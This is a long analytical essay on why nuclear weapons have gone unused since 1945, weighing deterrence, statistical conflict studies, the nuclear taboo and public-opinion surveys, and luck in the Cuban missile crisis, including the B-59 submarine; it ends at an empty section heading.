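India was less restrained in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, including some in Punjab, well outside the disputed territory. Pakistan struck back, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Neither used a nuclear weapon, which is consistent with deterrence. But Pakistan's arsenal, which may have kept India from attacking its heartland in 1999, did not do so in 2025.

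Deterrence seems to have worked in both directions in the war in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in 2022, NATO governments sent weapons but refused to send troops or close Ukraine's airspace to Russian aircraft. Russia did not bomb the depots in Poland that the weapons passed through. Both sides had reasons to fear a wider war, and the risk that it could turn nuclear was among the most important.

### Attacks on states with the bomb

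States without nuclear weapons have attacked nuclear-armed ones. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982. In August 2024, Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months.

Waltz explains the 1973 attack on Israel by arguing that nuclear threats do not protect disputed territory, because few people would believe that a country would risk destruction to keep it. Egypt and Syria attacked land that Israel had occupied six years earlier. The same explanation works for the Falklands, which Argentina claimed. But the exception is large, since it also covers Kashmir and many other places where nuclear-armed states might fight. Jervis also points out that Syria nearly pushed Israel off the Golan Heights, and that Israel then had no reason to be confident that the Syrians would stop at its own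 border.

These wars pose a bigger problem for deterrence as an explanation of non-use. Israel and Britain failed to deter an attack, then did not use nuclear weapons against opponents that had none. The United States also refrained from using them against non-nuclear opponents in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain this restraint, because the opponents could not retaliate in kind.

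Waltz's partial solution is that a state that used nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear opponent could not be sure how other nuclear powers would react. That is a plausible explanation for restraint by Israel, since Egypt and Syria had Soviet support, and by Russia, which has to consider NATO's response. It is much less plausible for Britain, since no nuclear power was likely to attack it on Argentina's behalf.

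The threat of nuclear retaliation also cannot explain non-use in the years before August 1949, when the United States was the only nuclear power. Some Americans then favoured a preventive atomic attack on the Soviet Union, but the Soviet army was a deterrent. Mueller notes that General Omar Bradley and others called such an attack folly because the Soviets could still respond by invading Western Europe, which would lead to another long and bloody war.

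Nuclear weapons may also be unsuitable for most of what states want from weaker opponents. *Standoffs*, a study of more than 200 threats intended to force another state to do something, argues that taking territory or rescuing hostages requires other tools, and that the harm to the threatening state from using nuclear weapons would outweigh the gain when its survival is not at stake. This explanation does not depend on fear of retaliation, and it may account for Britain's use of ships and soldiers to recapture the Falklands.

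### The statistical studies

Researchers have tried to measure deterrence by comparing pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons. These studies measure war and lesser conflicts, not nuclear use, but if nuclear weapons prevent wars, they also remove many of the occasions for using them.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared all pairs of states and distinguished low-level disputes from wars. He estimated that war was about 2.7 million times less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but found that such pairs took more risks in minor disputes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. When only one state had nuclear weapons, both disputes and war were more likely.

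No historical record could support that number. Bailo and Goldsmith count 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, and 1,115 pair-years (one for each year in which both states in a pair had the bomb). Even if none of these pairs had ever fought a war, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their yearly chance of war at about 0.27%. And if every other pair of states had also gone to war every year, the data would show only that nuclear pairs were at least 370 times less likely to do so.

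Bell and Miller (2013) reran the analysis with Rauchhaus's data and code. They traced the huge figure to a computational error, which had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. With what they considered a better method, nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than non-nuclear pairs. They were also no more likely to fight at low levels, once the analysis allowed for how much they had fought before getting the bomb. The published version, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), reports that pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons did have more low-level conflict, but no more wars. Bell and Miller think this is because states that acquire the bomb expand their interests and get into disputes with new opponents.

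The lack of a significant effect does not rule out a real one. If each pair of ordinary rivals had a 0.1% chance of war each year, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no wars in 1,115 pair-years. Even a record with no wars would therefore not distinguish well between strong deterrence and none, and this record includes the Kargil War, which passed the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.

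The comparison group is another problem. Bailo and Goldsmith's figures use an index of conflict on which the worst case scored 7.

| Nuclear weapons in the pair | Number of pairs | Pair-years, 1954–2010 | Average conflict level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One state | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both states | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Conflict was 25 times worse among the nuclear pairs, but nuclear weapons may not be the cause, because most of the non-nuclear pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have little reason to fight. Twenty-five of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict, including allies such as Britain and France, while the five most hostile pairs account for about 85% of the total.

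Bailo and Goldsmith studied three hostile pairs separately: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each, they combined data from other pairs to estimate how much conflict there would have been if the two countries had not both had nuclear weapons, then compared the estimate with the actual level of conflict. Only one of the three pairs fitted the stability-instability paradox. This method suits the question better than pooling all pairs of countries, but three cases are too few to support a general rule.

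Other studies find some deterrent effect. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more reluctant to turn to violence, though crises were about as common with nuclear weapons as without them. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, a reanalysis of Bell and Miller's work, finds that nuclear-armed states are less likely to be targets in military disputes. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) argues that earlier results were mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflicts, which the paper finds are significantly more common between nuclear-armed states. Together, these studies make it reasonable to believe that nuclear weapons discourage some attacks, but they do not show how many, and they do not support the idea that war between nuclear powers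 is practically impossible.

### Would there have been a war anyway?

Mueller argues that the superpowers would probably have stayed at peace even without nuclear weapons. They remembered the Second World War, which had killed some 50 million people. Both had come out of it dominant in their own spheres and had little to gain from another war. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest. Both countries also expected that a small war between them could easily become a large one.

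Mueller adds that Stalin had seen what American industry could do. During the war the United States had sent the Soviet Union supplies including 409,526 trucks and 1,966 locomotives. Even if the Red Army had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the Americans from rearming and coming back. Mueller compares a nuclear war to jumping from the 50th floor and a repeat of the Second World War to jumping from the 5th. The first is more terrifying, but anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying will avoid both.

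Jervis agrees that the superpowers were fairly satisfied, but thinks Mueller underestimates how much worse a nuclear war would be than another conventional world war. Most people in the defeated countries survived the Second World War, and many went on to prosper. The Allies were arguably better off for having fought. Conventional wars can also be won quickly and with light losses, as Germany showed in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967, so without nuclear weapons one side might eventually have come to believe it could win that way.

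Mueller concedes that nobody can rerun the Cold War without the bomb. He also grants that nuclear weapons would probably help if a reckless leader like Hitler took over a major power, though he sees them as insurance against an unlikely calamity. His argument is convincing for the United States and the Soviet Union, but it does not apply easily to India and Pakistan, which had fought three wars by 1971 and were never both content with the border in Kashmir.

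If Mueller is right about the superpowers, deterrence had few attacks to prevent during the Cold War. But *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* points out that both alliances spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional assault by the other. This suggests that they were less sure of each other's peaceful intentions, and of deterrence, than the two theories imply.

### Why a record without failures is weak evidence

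The yearly probability of nuclear use depends on how often a state would launch a nuclear attack without deterrence, and on how often deterrence prevents it. If a state would otherwise attack in 10% of years and deterrence works 99% of the time, the yearly probability of use is 0.1%. The probability is the same if a state would otherwise attack in only 0.2% of years and deterrence works half the time. Both combinations fit the record equally well, so we can't determine from the record whether deterrence is very reliable or is much less reliable but was rarely needed.

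The sixteen wars between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states are the best available evidence of how states behave when deterrence is absent. None involved nuclear use, which puts the 95% upper bound on the chance of use at about 17% per war. States were evidently reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when their opponents could not retaliate with them.

Suppose that, without fear of retaliation, nuclear-armed rivals would have used nuclear weapons in one crisis out of twenty. The chance that all 23 crises between them since 1945 would have passed without nuclear use is 31%. With perfect deterrence it would be 100%, so the record is only about three times as likely with perfect deterrence as with none. The evidence for deterrence would be much stronger if one crisis in six would otherwise have gone nuclear. That is possible, because rivals with nuclear weapons often have more at stake than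 Britain had in the Falklands, but it is a judgement about the crises that counting them cannot confirm.

### What must stay true

If deterrence is the main reason for non-use, the length of the record matters less for forecasting than whether the conditions for deterrence persist. Deterrence requires states to keep forces that can survive a first strike, and their opponents to believe that those forces might be used. Each side must know roughly which interests the other would fight a nuclear war to protect. Potential attackers must also expect to be identified. Waltz assumed that a state could never rely on staying anonymous, but someone planning a covert attack might disagree. A new technology that could locate every hidden missile would raise the risk at once, however long nuclear weapons had gone unused.

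Even perfect deterrence prevents only deliberate attacks by people who fear the consequences. Jervis lists inadvertence, loss of control and irrationality as other ways a war could begin. If the yearly chance of a deliberate attack were 0.5%, and the chance of a launch through a false alarm or without authority were 0.3%, making deterrence ten times as effective against deliberate attacks would reduce the total only from about 0.8% to 0.35%. Putting missiles on higher alert might strengthen deterrence but increase the total risk, because leaders would have less time to recognise a false alarm. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with Waltz, Scott Sagan makes the related argument that new nuclear states lack adequate organisational controls over their weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only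 once.

The threat of retaliation can make misreading an opponent more dangerous. A leader who wrongly believes an attack is coming may strike first to limit the damage. Jervis notes that states have gone to war even when both sides mainly wanted to keep what they had, because what one considered necessary for its security looked threatening to the other.

Deterrence is also weakest against a leader with nothing left to lose. Waltz finds it easy to believe that Hitler would have fired nuclear weapons as the Allied armies advanced in 1945 if he could have, whatever the consequences for Germany. He offers two reassurances. A defeated leader's subordinates may disobey, as Germans apparently did when Hitler ordered the use of gas that year. And other countries will avoid pushing a nuclear-armed state to total defeat. The second reassurance depends on the winning side's restraint. No nuclear-armed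 state has come close enough to conquest to test either one, except perhaps Israel for a few days in October 1973.

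## How much does a taboo on nuclear use explain?

Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain why nuclear-armed states have held back against opponents without nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral prohibition helped to restrain them. She defines a taboo as an especially forceful norm (a shared standard of right and wrong) against something dangerous. The nuclear taboo is the belief that nobody should use nuclear weapons first. This belief is distinct from non-use itself; otherwise, 81 years without use would prove by definition that the taboo exists.

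Tannenwald claims that without the taboo, some state would probably have used nuclear weapons during the Cold War. She does not claim that the taboo is the only cause of non-use, or even that it explains most of it.

### Taboo, tradition and convention

The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to speak of a "tradition of non-use", which rests on reputation and precedent. A leader might see nothing wrong with nuclear weapons but still hold back, because using one would make his country an outcast and encourage other states to use theirs.

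*An Astonishing Sixty Years*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (2005), describes an unwritten convention that nuclear weapons are different from all others. By the end of the 1950s the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, but people still put them in a separate category. Schelling thinks this is useful because "no nuclear weapons" is a clear line, unlike "only small ones". He also thinks the convention grows stronger with each year that states observe it. In September 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had "loosed the atom against another" for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling takes this to mean that the record of restraint had itself become worth preserving.

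The three accounts differ most over nuclear use that could stay secret. A leader who believes that nuclear use is wrong would still refuse, while one who cares only about reputation would not. But Tannenwald also attributes restraint to the taboo when leaders hold back because other people would be outraged, and Paul could attribute the same restraint to his tradition. To that extent the dispute is about labels, but the leader's motive still matters for forecasting, because a leader with no moral objection of his own may stop holding back once he expects less outrage.

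Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, replies to sceptics who suspect that the "taboo" is only prudence or the interests of the strongest states. She argues that the United States spent years opposing any ban on using nuclear weapons, while protest movements, the United Nations and states without the bomb pressed for one. She grants that the taboo is odd, because no treaty binding the nuclear powers forbids nuclear use outright, and states may own nuclear weapons and rehearse using them.

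### Korea

In November 1950 Chinese troops entered the Korean War and threatened to overwhelm the American-led forces. President Truman's military chiefs advised against using atomic bombs. They had too few to spare any for use outside Europe, they saw few good targets in Korea, and they feared that if the bombs failed to decide the battle, the Soviet Union would be less afraid of them afterwards.

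But American officials also worried about how other countries would react. One State Department officer warned that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster". When Truman let slip at a press conference that its use was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington to talk him out of it. Dean Rusk, then a senior diplomat, recalled that America's largest conventional bomb had barely damaged a dam on the Yalu River, and that Truman still refused to use a nuclear weapon on it. But in April 1951 the American commander in Korea received authority to launch an atomic strike if China mounted a major air attack from outside the country.

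President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any others. Seven times that spring, his National Security Council discussed using them. At one of these meetings his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". This is some of Tannenwald's best evidence. Dulles deplored the inhibition and was speaking in private, so he had no obvious reason to invent it.

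In May, however, the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons the following year if the peace talks broke down. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Because American leaders had already planned to break the taboo, it cannot explain much of why the war ended without nuclear use. Tannenwald makes the more modest claim that the taboo discouraged leaders from using the bomb casually and gave the talks more time.

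### Vietnam

The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, although it had many and North Vietnam had none. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the actual war caused. He said fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had played very little part in the decision not to use them.

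Johnson's officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In September 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up progress in the war. The last was to devastate part of North Vietnam with low-yield nuclear weapons, which he labelled "virtually unthinkable". Early in 1968, during the siege of American marines at Khe Sanh, the US commander in Vietnam set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington quickly shut it down because they feared a leak.

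In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, came close to testing why people objected to nuclear use when he described hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would have only conventional effects on the target, and in another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners opposed them all, so fallout and civilian deaths cannot have been their only concern. But someone who only wanted to preserve Schelling's clear line would have objected too.

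Tannenwald thinks President Nixon had no such scruples. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, helped draw up Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have refrained if he could have used nuclear weapons secretly, which makes him a better example of Paul's tradition than of a taboo. He may not be a good example of either, because Duck Hook was largely conventional and the protesters opposed the whole war, so its cancellation is weak evidence about attitudes to nuclear weapons in particular.

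### The 1991 Gulf War

When the United States and its allies went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, they had almost 1,000 nuclear weapons on ships in the Persian Gulf. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and many of its troops were massed in the desert, far from civilians. President Bush nevertheless decided in December 1990 that he would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used its chemical weapons.

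The reasons officials gave differed from those of 1950. Colin Powell, the country's top military officer, told the defence secretary that "we're not going to let that genie loose". Bush's chief of staff reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that". To Tannenwald, such remarks show that by 1991 American leaders saw nuclear use as incompatible with being a civilised country. They were still willing to let Iraq fear it, a policy the secretary of state called "calculated ambiguity".

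Schelling is less sure that restraint would have survived a disaster. He thinks that if a chemical attack had devastated American troops and the president had felt compelled to escalate, the armed forces would have chosen battlefield nuclear weapons, which they had trained to use. Iraq launched no such attack. Bush's decision is good evidence of what he intended, but he could have changed his mind after thousands of American deaths.

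### Would they have held back anyway?

In each of these cases leaders also had reasons that would have made sense to someone with no moral objection to nuclear weapons.

| Decision | Reasons that need no taboo | Evidence of a taboo |
|---|---|---|
| Truman in Korea, 1950–51 | Few bombs, doubtful targets, the needs of Europe | Truman's revulsion, outrage abroad |
| Eisenhower in Korea, 1953 | China accepted a truce | Private complaints from officials who wanted to break it |
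| Johnson in Vietnam | Risk of a wider war with China | Reluctance even to study the option |
| Nixon in Vietnam, 1969 | Re-election, relations with Moscow and Beijing | Fear of other people's outrage |
| Bush in the Gulf, 1991 | Conventional forces were enough, and the coalition was fragile | Officials called nuclear use unthinkable |

Tannenwald replies that some of the reasons in the middle column were effects of the taboo. Officers who opposed using the bomb in Korea tended to find no good targets, while those who favoured it found many. Researchers working with the American command reported in March 1951 that targets existed but that the troops were not ready to attack them with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald thinks the troops were not ready partly because Truman had been reluctant to prepare for nuclear war. Similarly, conventional forces were enough in 1991 partly because the United States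 had spent decades building alternatives to weapons it did not want to use.

This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a shortage of targets or a surplus of conventional bombs can count as an effect of the taboo, hardly any reason for restraint could be evidence against the theory.

Tannenwald finds scant evidence that officials in the early Cold War worried about showing the world that nuclear weapons were usable, and Schelling does not recall that concern being important in Korea either. In 1950 non-use was only five years old, so there was hardly a tradition to protect. Concern for precedent therefore does little to explain the first years of restraint, though it could explain a good deal by 1991. By contrast, the public's horror of the bomb and the shortage of bombs were both already present in 1950. The shortage had ended by 1953, when the American stockpile had grown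 from 250 weapons in 1949 to 1,187.

That three wars ended without nuclear use is weak evidence by itself. If American leaders had no inhibitions and a one-in-three chance of using nuclear weapons in each war, there would still be about a 30% chance that they used none in all three. The case for the taboo therefore depends on what officials said in private. That evidence is good for the United States, but Tannenwald admits that an open democracy may be an easy case for her theory. Schelling offers the Soviet Union as a harder one. It lost a long war in Afghanistan, and he never heard anyone discuss whether it might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Soviet leaders may have shared the inhibition, or the weapons may just have been useless against scattered guerrillas.

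### Asking the public

If people think nuclear use is wrong whatever the benefits, offering them larger benefits should not change their minds much. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this with a survey experiment on Americans. One scenario was the discovery of an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria (Washington Monthly, *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo*, 2011). Respondents said whether they would approve of a nuclear strike and whether they would prefer it to a conventional one.

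Support for the nuclear strike rose sharply when it was more likely than a conventional one to destroy the target. Those who opposed it seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That fits Paul's tradition much better than a taboo. Press told Pacific Standard, in *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, that the team had expected to find a strong aversion to nuclear use.

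In 2017 Sagan and Valentino recreated the choice of August 1945 with an imaginary war against Iran. Respondents chose between a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear attack on an Iranian city. About 60% approved of the nuclear attack even when it would kill 2 million civilians. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that a deep hatred of Iran might explain this, and finds such feelings in the respondents' written answers. If so, the figure may reflect Americans' attitudes to Iran more than their attitudes to nuclear weapons.

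The two men have published a series of such studies, which CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* traces from 2013 to 2025. In a 2022 study with Janina Dill, they surveyed people in Britain, France and Israel as well as the United States, and found no firm public refusal to use nuclear weapons in those three countries either.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object that the survey scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes. Their own experiment, run before the 2016 presidential election, used Donald Trump's actual remarks about nuclear weapons. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery challenged the Iran survey because it asked people what they preferred and approved of, but not whether the attack would be ethical or legal. They found that Americans cared more about sparing civilians than the original results suggested.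 This is a fair objection to the 60% figure, but it gives less support to the idea of a nuclear taboo, since people who object to killing 2 million civilians should object whatever the weapon.

### From the public to the president

Tannenwald thinks the taboo restrained American presidents through opinion at home, opinion abroad and their own convictions. The surveys are mainly evidence about opinion at home. They suggest that the public would not uniformly oppose a president who was determined to use nuclear weapons and had a persuasive military reason.

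But presidents are restrained by the reaction they expect, which may be quite different from what a survey would find. Eisenhower believed in 1958 that half of American opinion opposed his reliance on nuclear weapons. Nixon expected an uproar at home and abroad. Voters might have been more willing to accept nuclear use than either man expected.

Survey respondents also answer alone, whereas a president may hear objections from allies. And the people who advise presidents may oppose nuclear use more strongly than the public does. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, later said that he had privately urged both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, and that both had agreed. His recollection could be self-serving, but he was not merely defending the government's position, because official policy was to threaten first use.

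People can also oppose nuclear weapons in general but support a particular strike. Tannenwald reports that after the war 80% of Americans approved of the bombings of Japan, and that by 1954 most opposed using nuclear weapons first. The surveys suggest that this opposition is real but weakens under pressure. It would prevent casual use, which is roughly what Tannenwald says it did in 1953, but would be less likely to prevent use in a desperate war.

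### Is the taboo eroding?

Those who think the taboo is eroding point first to how leaders talk. Wavell Room's *The Gradual Erosion of the Nuclear Taboo* (2025) cites an Israeli minister's statement that a nuclear attack on Gaza was an option, and President Trump's comparison of American strikes on Iran to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It adds that Russia has widened its nuclear doctrine to allow a nuclear response to a conventional attack by a non-nuclear state allied to a nuclear power. E-International Relations' *From Hiroshima to Ukraine* argues that Russia's threats over Ukraine have normalized discussion of nuclear use. It also notes that in October 2025 Trump announced a return to nuclear testing after a pause of more than thirty years.

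The same essay gives the main counterargument, that Russia has used no nuclear weapon despite severe strain. Even the Israeli minister's remark is ambiguous evidence. It caused international outrage, and the government suspended him from cabinet meetings, as should happen when someone violates a working norm.

Most of these signs of erosion also appeared in the 1950s, often more strongly. In 1953 Eisenhower approved a policy under which nuclear weapons would be "as available for use as other munitions". In 1955 he said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets just as one would use a bullet. Schelling remarks that leaders cannot easily dispel a taboo by pronouncing it extinct. Growing arsenals are also poor evidence of erosion, because the taboo took hold while the superpowers were building tens of thousands of warheads. But non-use in Ukraine is weak evidence that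 the taboo is intact, since Russia also has to fear NATO's response.

What leaders say in private would be better evidence, but it may take decades to emerge. One clause of Dulles's remarks to the National Security Council in March 1953 stayed classified until December 1996.

### What one breach could do

If a norm is the main cause of non-use, and each year of observance strengthens it, the yearly chance of use should fall over time. It might also jump if someone broke the norm. Suppose the yearly chance was 4% in 1945 and halves with every 20 years of non-use. It would now be about 0.24%, and the chance of use in the next ten years would be about 2%. If one use returned the yearly chance to 4%, and it then declined as before, the chance of another use in the following ten years would be almost 30%.

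These numbers are invented, and the record can't confirm them. Eighty-one years without use would have a probability of about one third under this model, compared with 44% at a constant 1% a year. But the two models give very different risks of further use after a first one. At a constant 1%, the chance of another use within ten years would still be just under 10%. If the norm matters as much as Schelling thought, preventing the first use would also prevent several others that might follow it.

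Another nuclear use might not completely erase the taboo. Armies used gas on a large scale in the First World War and mostly kept it off the battlefields of the Second, so a weapon can acquire a stigma after heavy use. Schelling asks whether the tradition of nuclear non-use could have recovered if it had been broken, and answers that nobody knows. A repeat of the horror of Hiroshima might have strengthened the prohibition. Michael Krepon, writing for the Stimson Center in 2015, thought a single explosion could have good effects only if it was small and took place on the user's own territory or at sea, other states quickly learned what had happened, and nobody escalated.

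Schelling also considers the possibility that nuclear weapons would have proved militarily effective, especially against an opponent that had none. Much would depend on how carefully the user confined them to military targets. The breach that most damaged the norm might therefore be one that won a battle and killed few civilians, because other governments would be less appalled by it and have more reason to copy it.

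## Can the record be put down to luck?

Deterrence and the nuclear taboo both explain non-use by the reasons leaders had for holding back. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, came to think that such reasons could not fully explain its peaceful end. *Luck in war* (Hatfield, 2013) quotes him as saying that the two sides avoided war because "we lucked out, absolutely lucked out".

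People who credit luck for the record can mean two things. They may mean that the risk of nuclear war was high and the world happened to avoid it. Or they may mean that the precautions against nuclear use did not decide the outcome. This second claim could be true even if the risk was low, just as a building may go unburgled while its night watchman sleeps because burglary was unlikely anyway. We can test the first claim against the record of non-use, because it is about a probability. The second is about causes, so testing it requires knowing what happened in particular crises.

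### Outcomes that nobody controlled

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has done the most to develop the watchman claim. He defines nuclear luck as at work when nuclear use is avoided independently of the practices meant to control the weapons, or because those practices fail. It would be a lucky failure, for example, if a broken radio kept an order to fire from arriving.

Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, traces overconfidence about nuclear crises to failures to learn from them. One failure is assuming that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into being careful, which he challenges with French records of the Cuban crisis. Another is the habit of inferring how crises work from theory instead of documents. He also worries that the last senior figures who lived through the Cuban crisis have died. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility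 at the end of the world(s)*, adds that a "survivability bias" keeps scholars from taking catastrophic outcomes seriously. This failure of imagination can occur whether or not survival distorts the historical record.

*What Luck Has to Do With It* (Kalanyos, 2025), a survey of this work, distinguishes luck from risk because nobody can calculate or control luck. It therefore criticises Alan Phillips, who thinks humanity may have survived through luck, for trying to put a probability on it. That seems too strict, since insurers can estimate how often car crashes happen even though nobody can predict an individual crash. Eighty-one years of non-use are evidence against a high average yearly risk, whether the cause was skill, fear or broken radios. The cause matters more for whether the same rate will continue, because governments can try to preserve good procedures but can't arrange for equipment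 to fail at the right moment.

McNamara is the best-known witness to credit luck, but Kalanyos notes that he argued against that explanation until later in life. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55* describes a January 1992 meeting between McNamara and Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader. In the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War*, McNamara said he learned at that meeting that 162 Soviet nuclear warheads had been in Cuba during the crisis, 90 of them for short-range weapons. This new information was a good reason for him to change his mind.

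Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, attributed its peaceful end to "plain dumb luck". He had wanted to bomb the missile sites, but Kennedy chose a blockade. Luck was a convenient explanation for Acheson, because it meant the blockade's success did not prove him wrong. But people with different interests agreed with him. Kalanyos lists General George Lee Butler, the last head of the American strategic bomber and missile command, and Nikolai Leonov, who was responsible for Cuba at the KGB.

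### Thirteen days in October

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to protect its new ally from an American invasion and partly to offset the American lead in long-range missiles. The United States then had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviets about 3,000, according to Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. On 16 October Kennedy learned that a U-2 spy plane had photographed the missiles. He had warned the Soviets in September not to put such weapons there. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he told his advisers, but he thought ignoring his own warning would now increase the danger.

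The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended attacking Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

In *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Sherwin (2020) gives several reasons why the crisis ended peacefully. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a war. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, persuaded Kennedy that diplomacy could work, and Kennedy rejected the Joint Chiefs' advice. Castro frightened Khrushchev into believing that the Americans were about to attack. Sherwin counts luck as one more cause, which is more convincing than treating the whole outcome as an accident.

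Chance made some things worse in the Cuban missile crisis. For political reasons, the United States had stopped spy flights over the parts of Cuba where the missiles were for six weeks before 16 October. Hatfield argues that an earlier flight would have found the missiles when they were less ready and given everyone more time. But Kennedy's advisers still had several days to deliberate in secret. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

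Ward Wilson, writing for Arms Control Wonk (2013), thinks the most important piece of luck concerned the plans to invade Cuba. Officials in Washington did not know that the Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear warheads. Hatfield says that the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, had authority to use them if American troops landed. That is disputable, because on 27 October Moscow ordered Pliyev not to use any nuclear weapons without its permission. He might have obeyed, but on the same day, while he was away from his command post, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Pliyev had told them not to fire without his approval unless they were under attack.

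Kennedy did not retaliate for the U-2. He had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how Europe stumbled into the First World War, and he feared losing control of events. Hatfield counts Kennedy's convictions as a kind of luck, because nobody chooses their own character. Pelopidas's narrower definition is more useful here, because Hatfield's makes nearly everything luck, including every good decision. On Pelopidas's definition, Kennedy's restraint counts against luck because it was a decision to keep control. The loss of control over the officers who fired the missile shows how luck could have mattered.

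Michael Dobbs, writing for the United States Institute of Peace (2008), also argues that the real danger of war came from events below the leaders' level that they could not control. His emphasis has become common. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* finds that recent histories tend to describe the crisis less as an American victory than as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe.

Some of the danger in such a crisis is deliberate. In Schelling's account, brinkmanship means letting a situation "get somewhat out of hand" so that the opponent backs down first. The threat is credible only if things really could go wrong. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott 2023) includes accidents and failures of self-control among the sources of risk. When brinkmanship works, deterrence and luck have both contributed, so it makes little sense to ask which of them prevented the war.

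### The submarine B-59

The American navy sent 183 ships to the Caribbean without knowing that four Soviet submarines in or near the area each carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped small practice charges to signal that it should surface. Washington had explained this signal to Moscow, but the submarine commanders later said nobody had told them.

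The most famous account of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and thinking that war might already have begun, ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's version, Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, helped calm Savitsky, and B-59 surfaced.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, doubted that Savitsky gave any such order. The historian Serhii Plokhy places the most dangerous moment after B-59 surfaced. In his account, an American aircraft flew over and fired flares, which Savitsky mistook for an attack, so he ordered the submarine to dive and prepare its torpedoes. A signalman carrying a searchlight got stuck in the hatch, which gave Arkhipov time to notice that an American ship was signalling an apology. The surviving officers also disagreed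 about whether a captain could use the nuclear torpedo without an order from Moscow.

How strongly B-59 supports the argument about luck depends on which account is right. If Plokhy is right, a man stuck in a hatch helped to prevent nuclear use, which is a clear case of Pelopidas's nuclear luck. Orlov's version is less clear. Consulting a senior officer is one way a navy keeps control, but Arkhipov could have sailed on a different submarine. If Ketov is right, there may have been little danger. The evidence is largely memories recorded decades later, so it can't support a precise estimate of how close B-59 came to firing.

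In *Facing Nuclear War*, Lebow and Pelopidas (2023) use counterfactuals, changing one detail of the past and asking what would have followed. They conclude that the risk of unintended escalation was higher than people generally assume. This method works well for finding ways a crisis could have gone wrong but less well for estimating how probable they were, since a historian looking for small changes that lead to war may overlook others that would have ended the crisis sooner.

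### How many crises can have been that dangerous?

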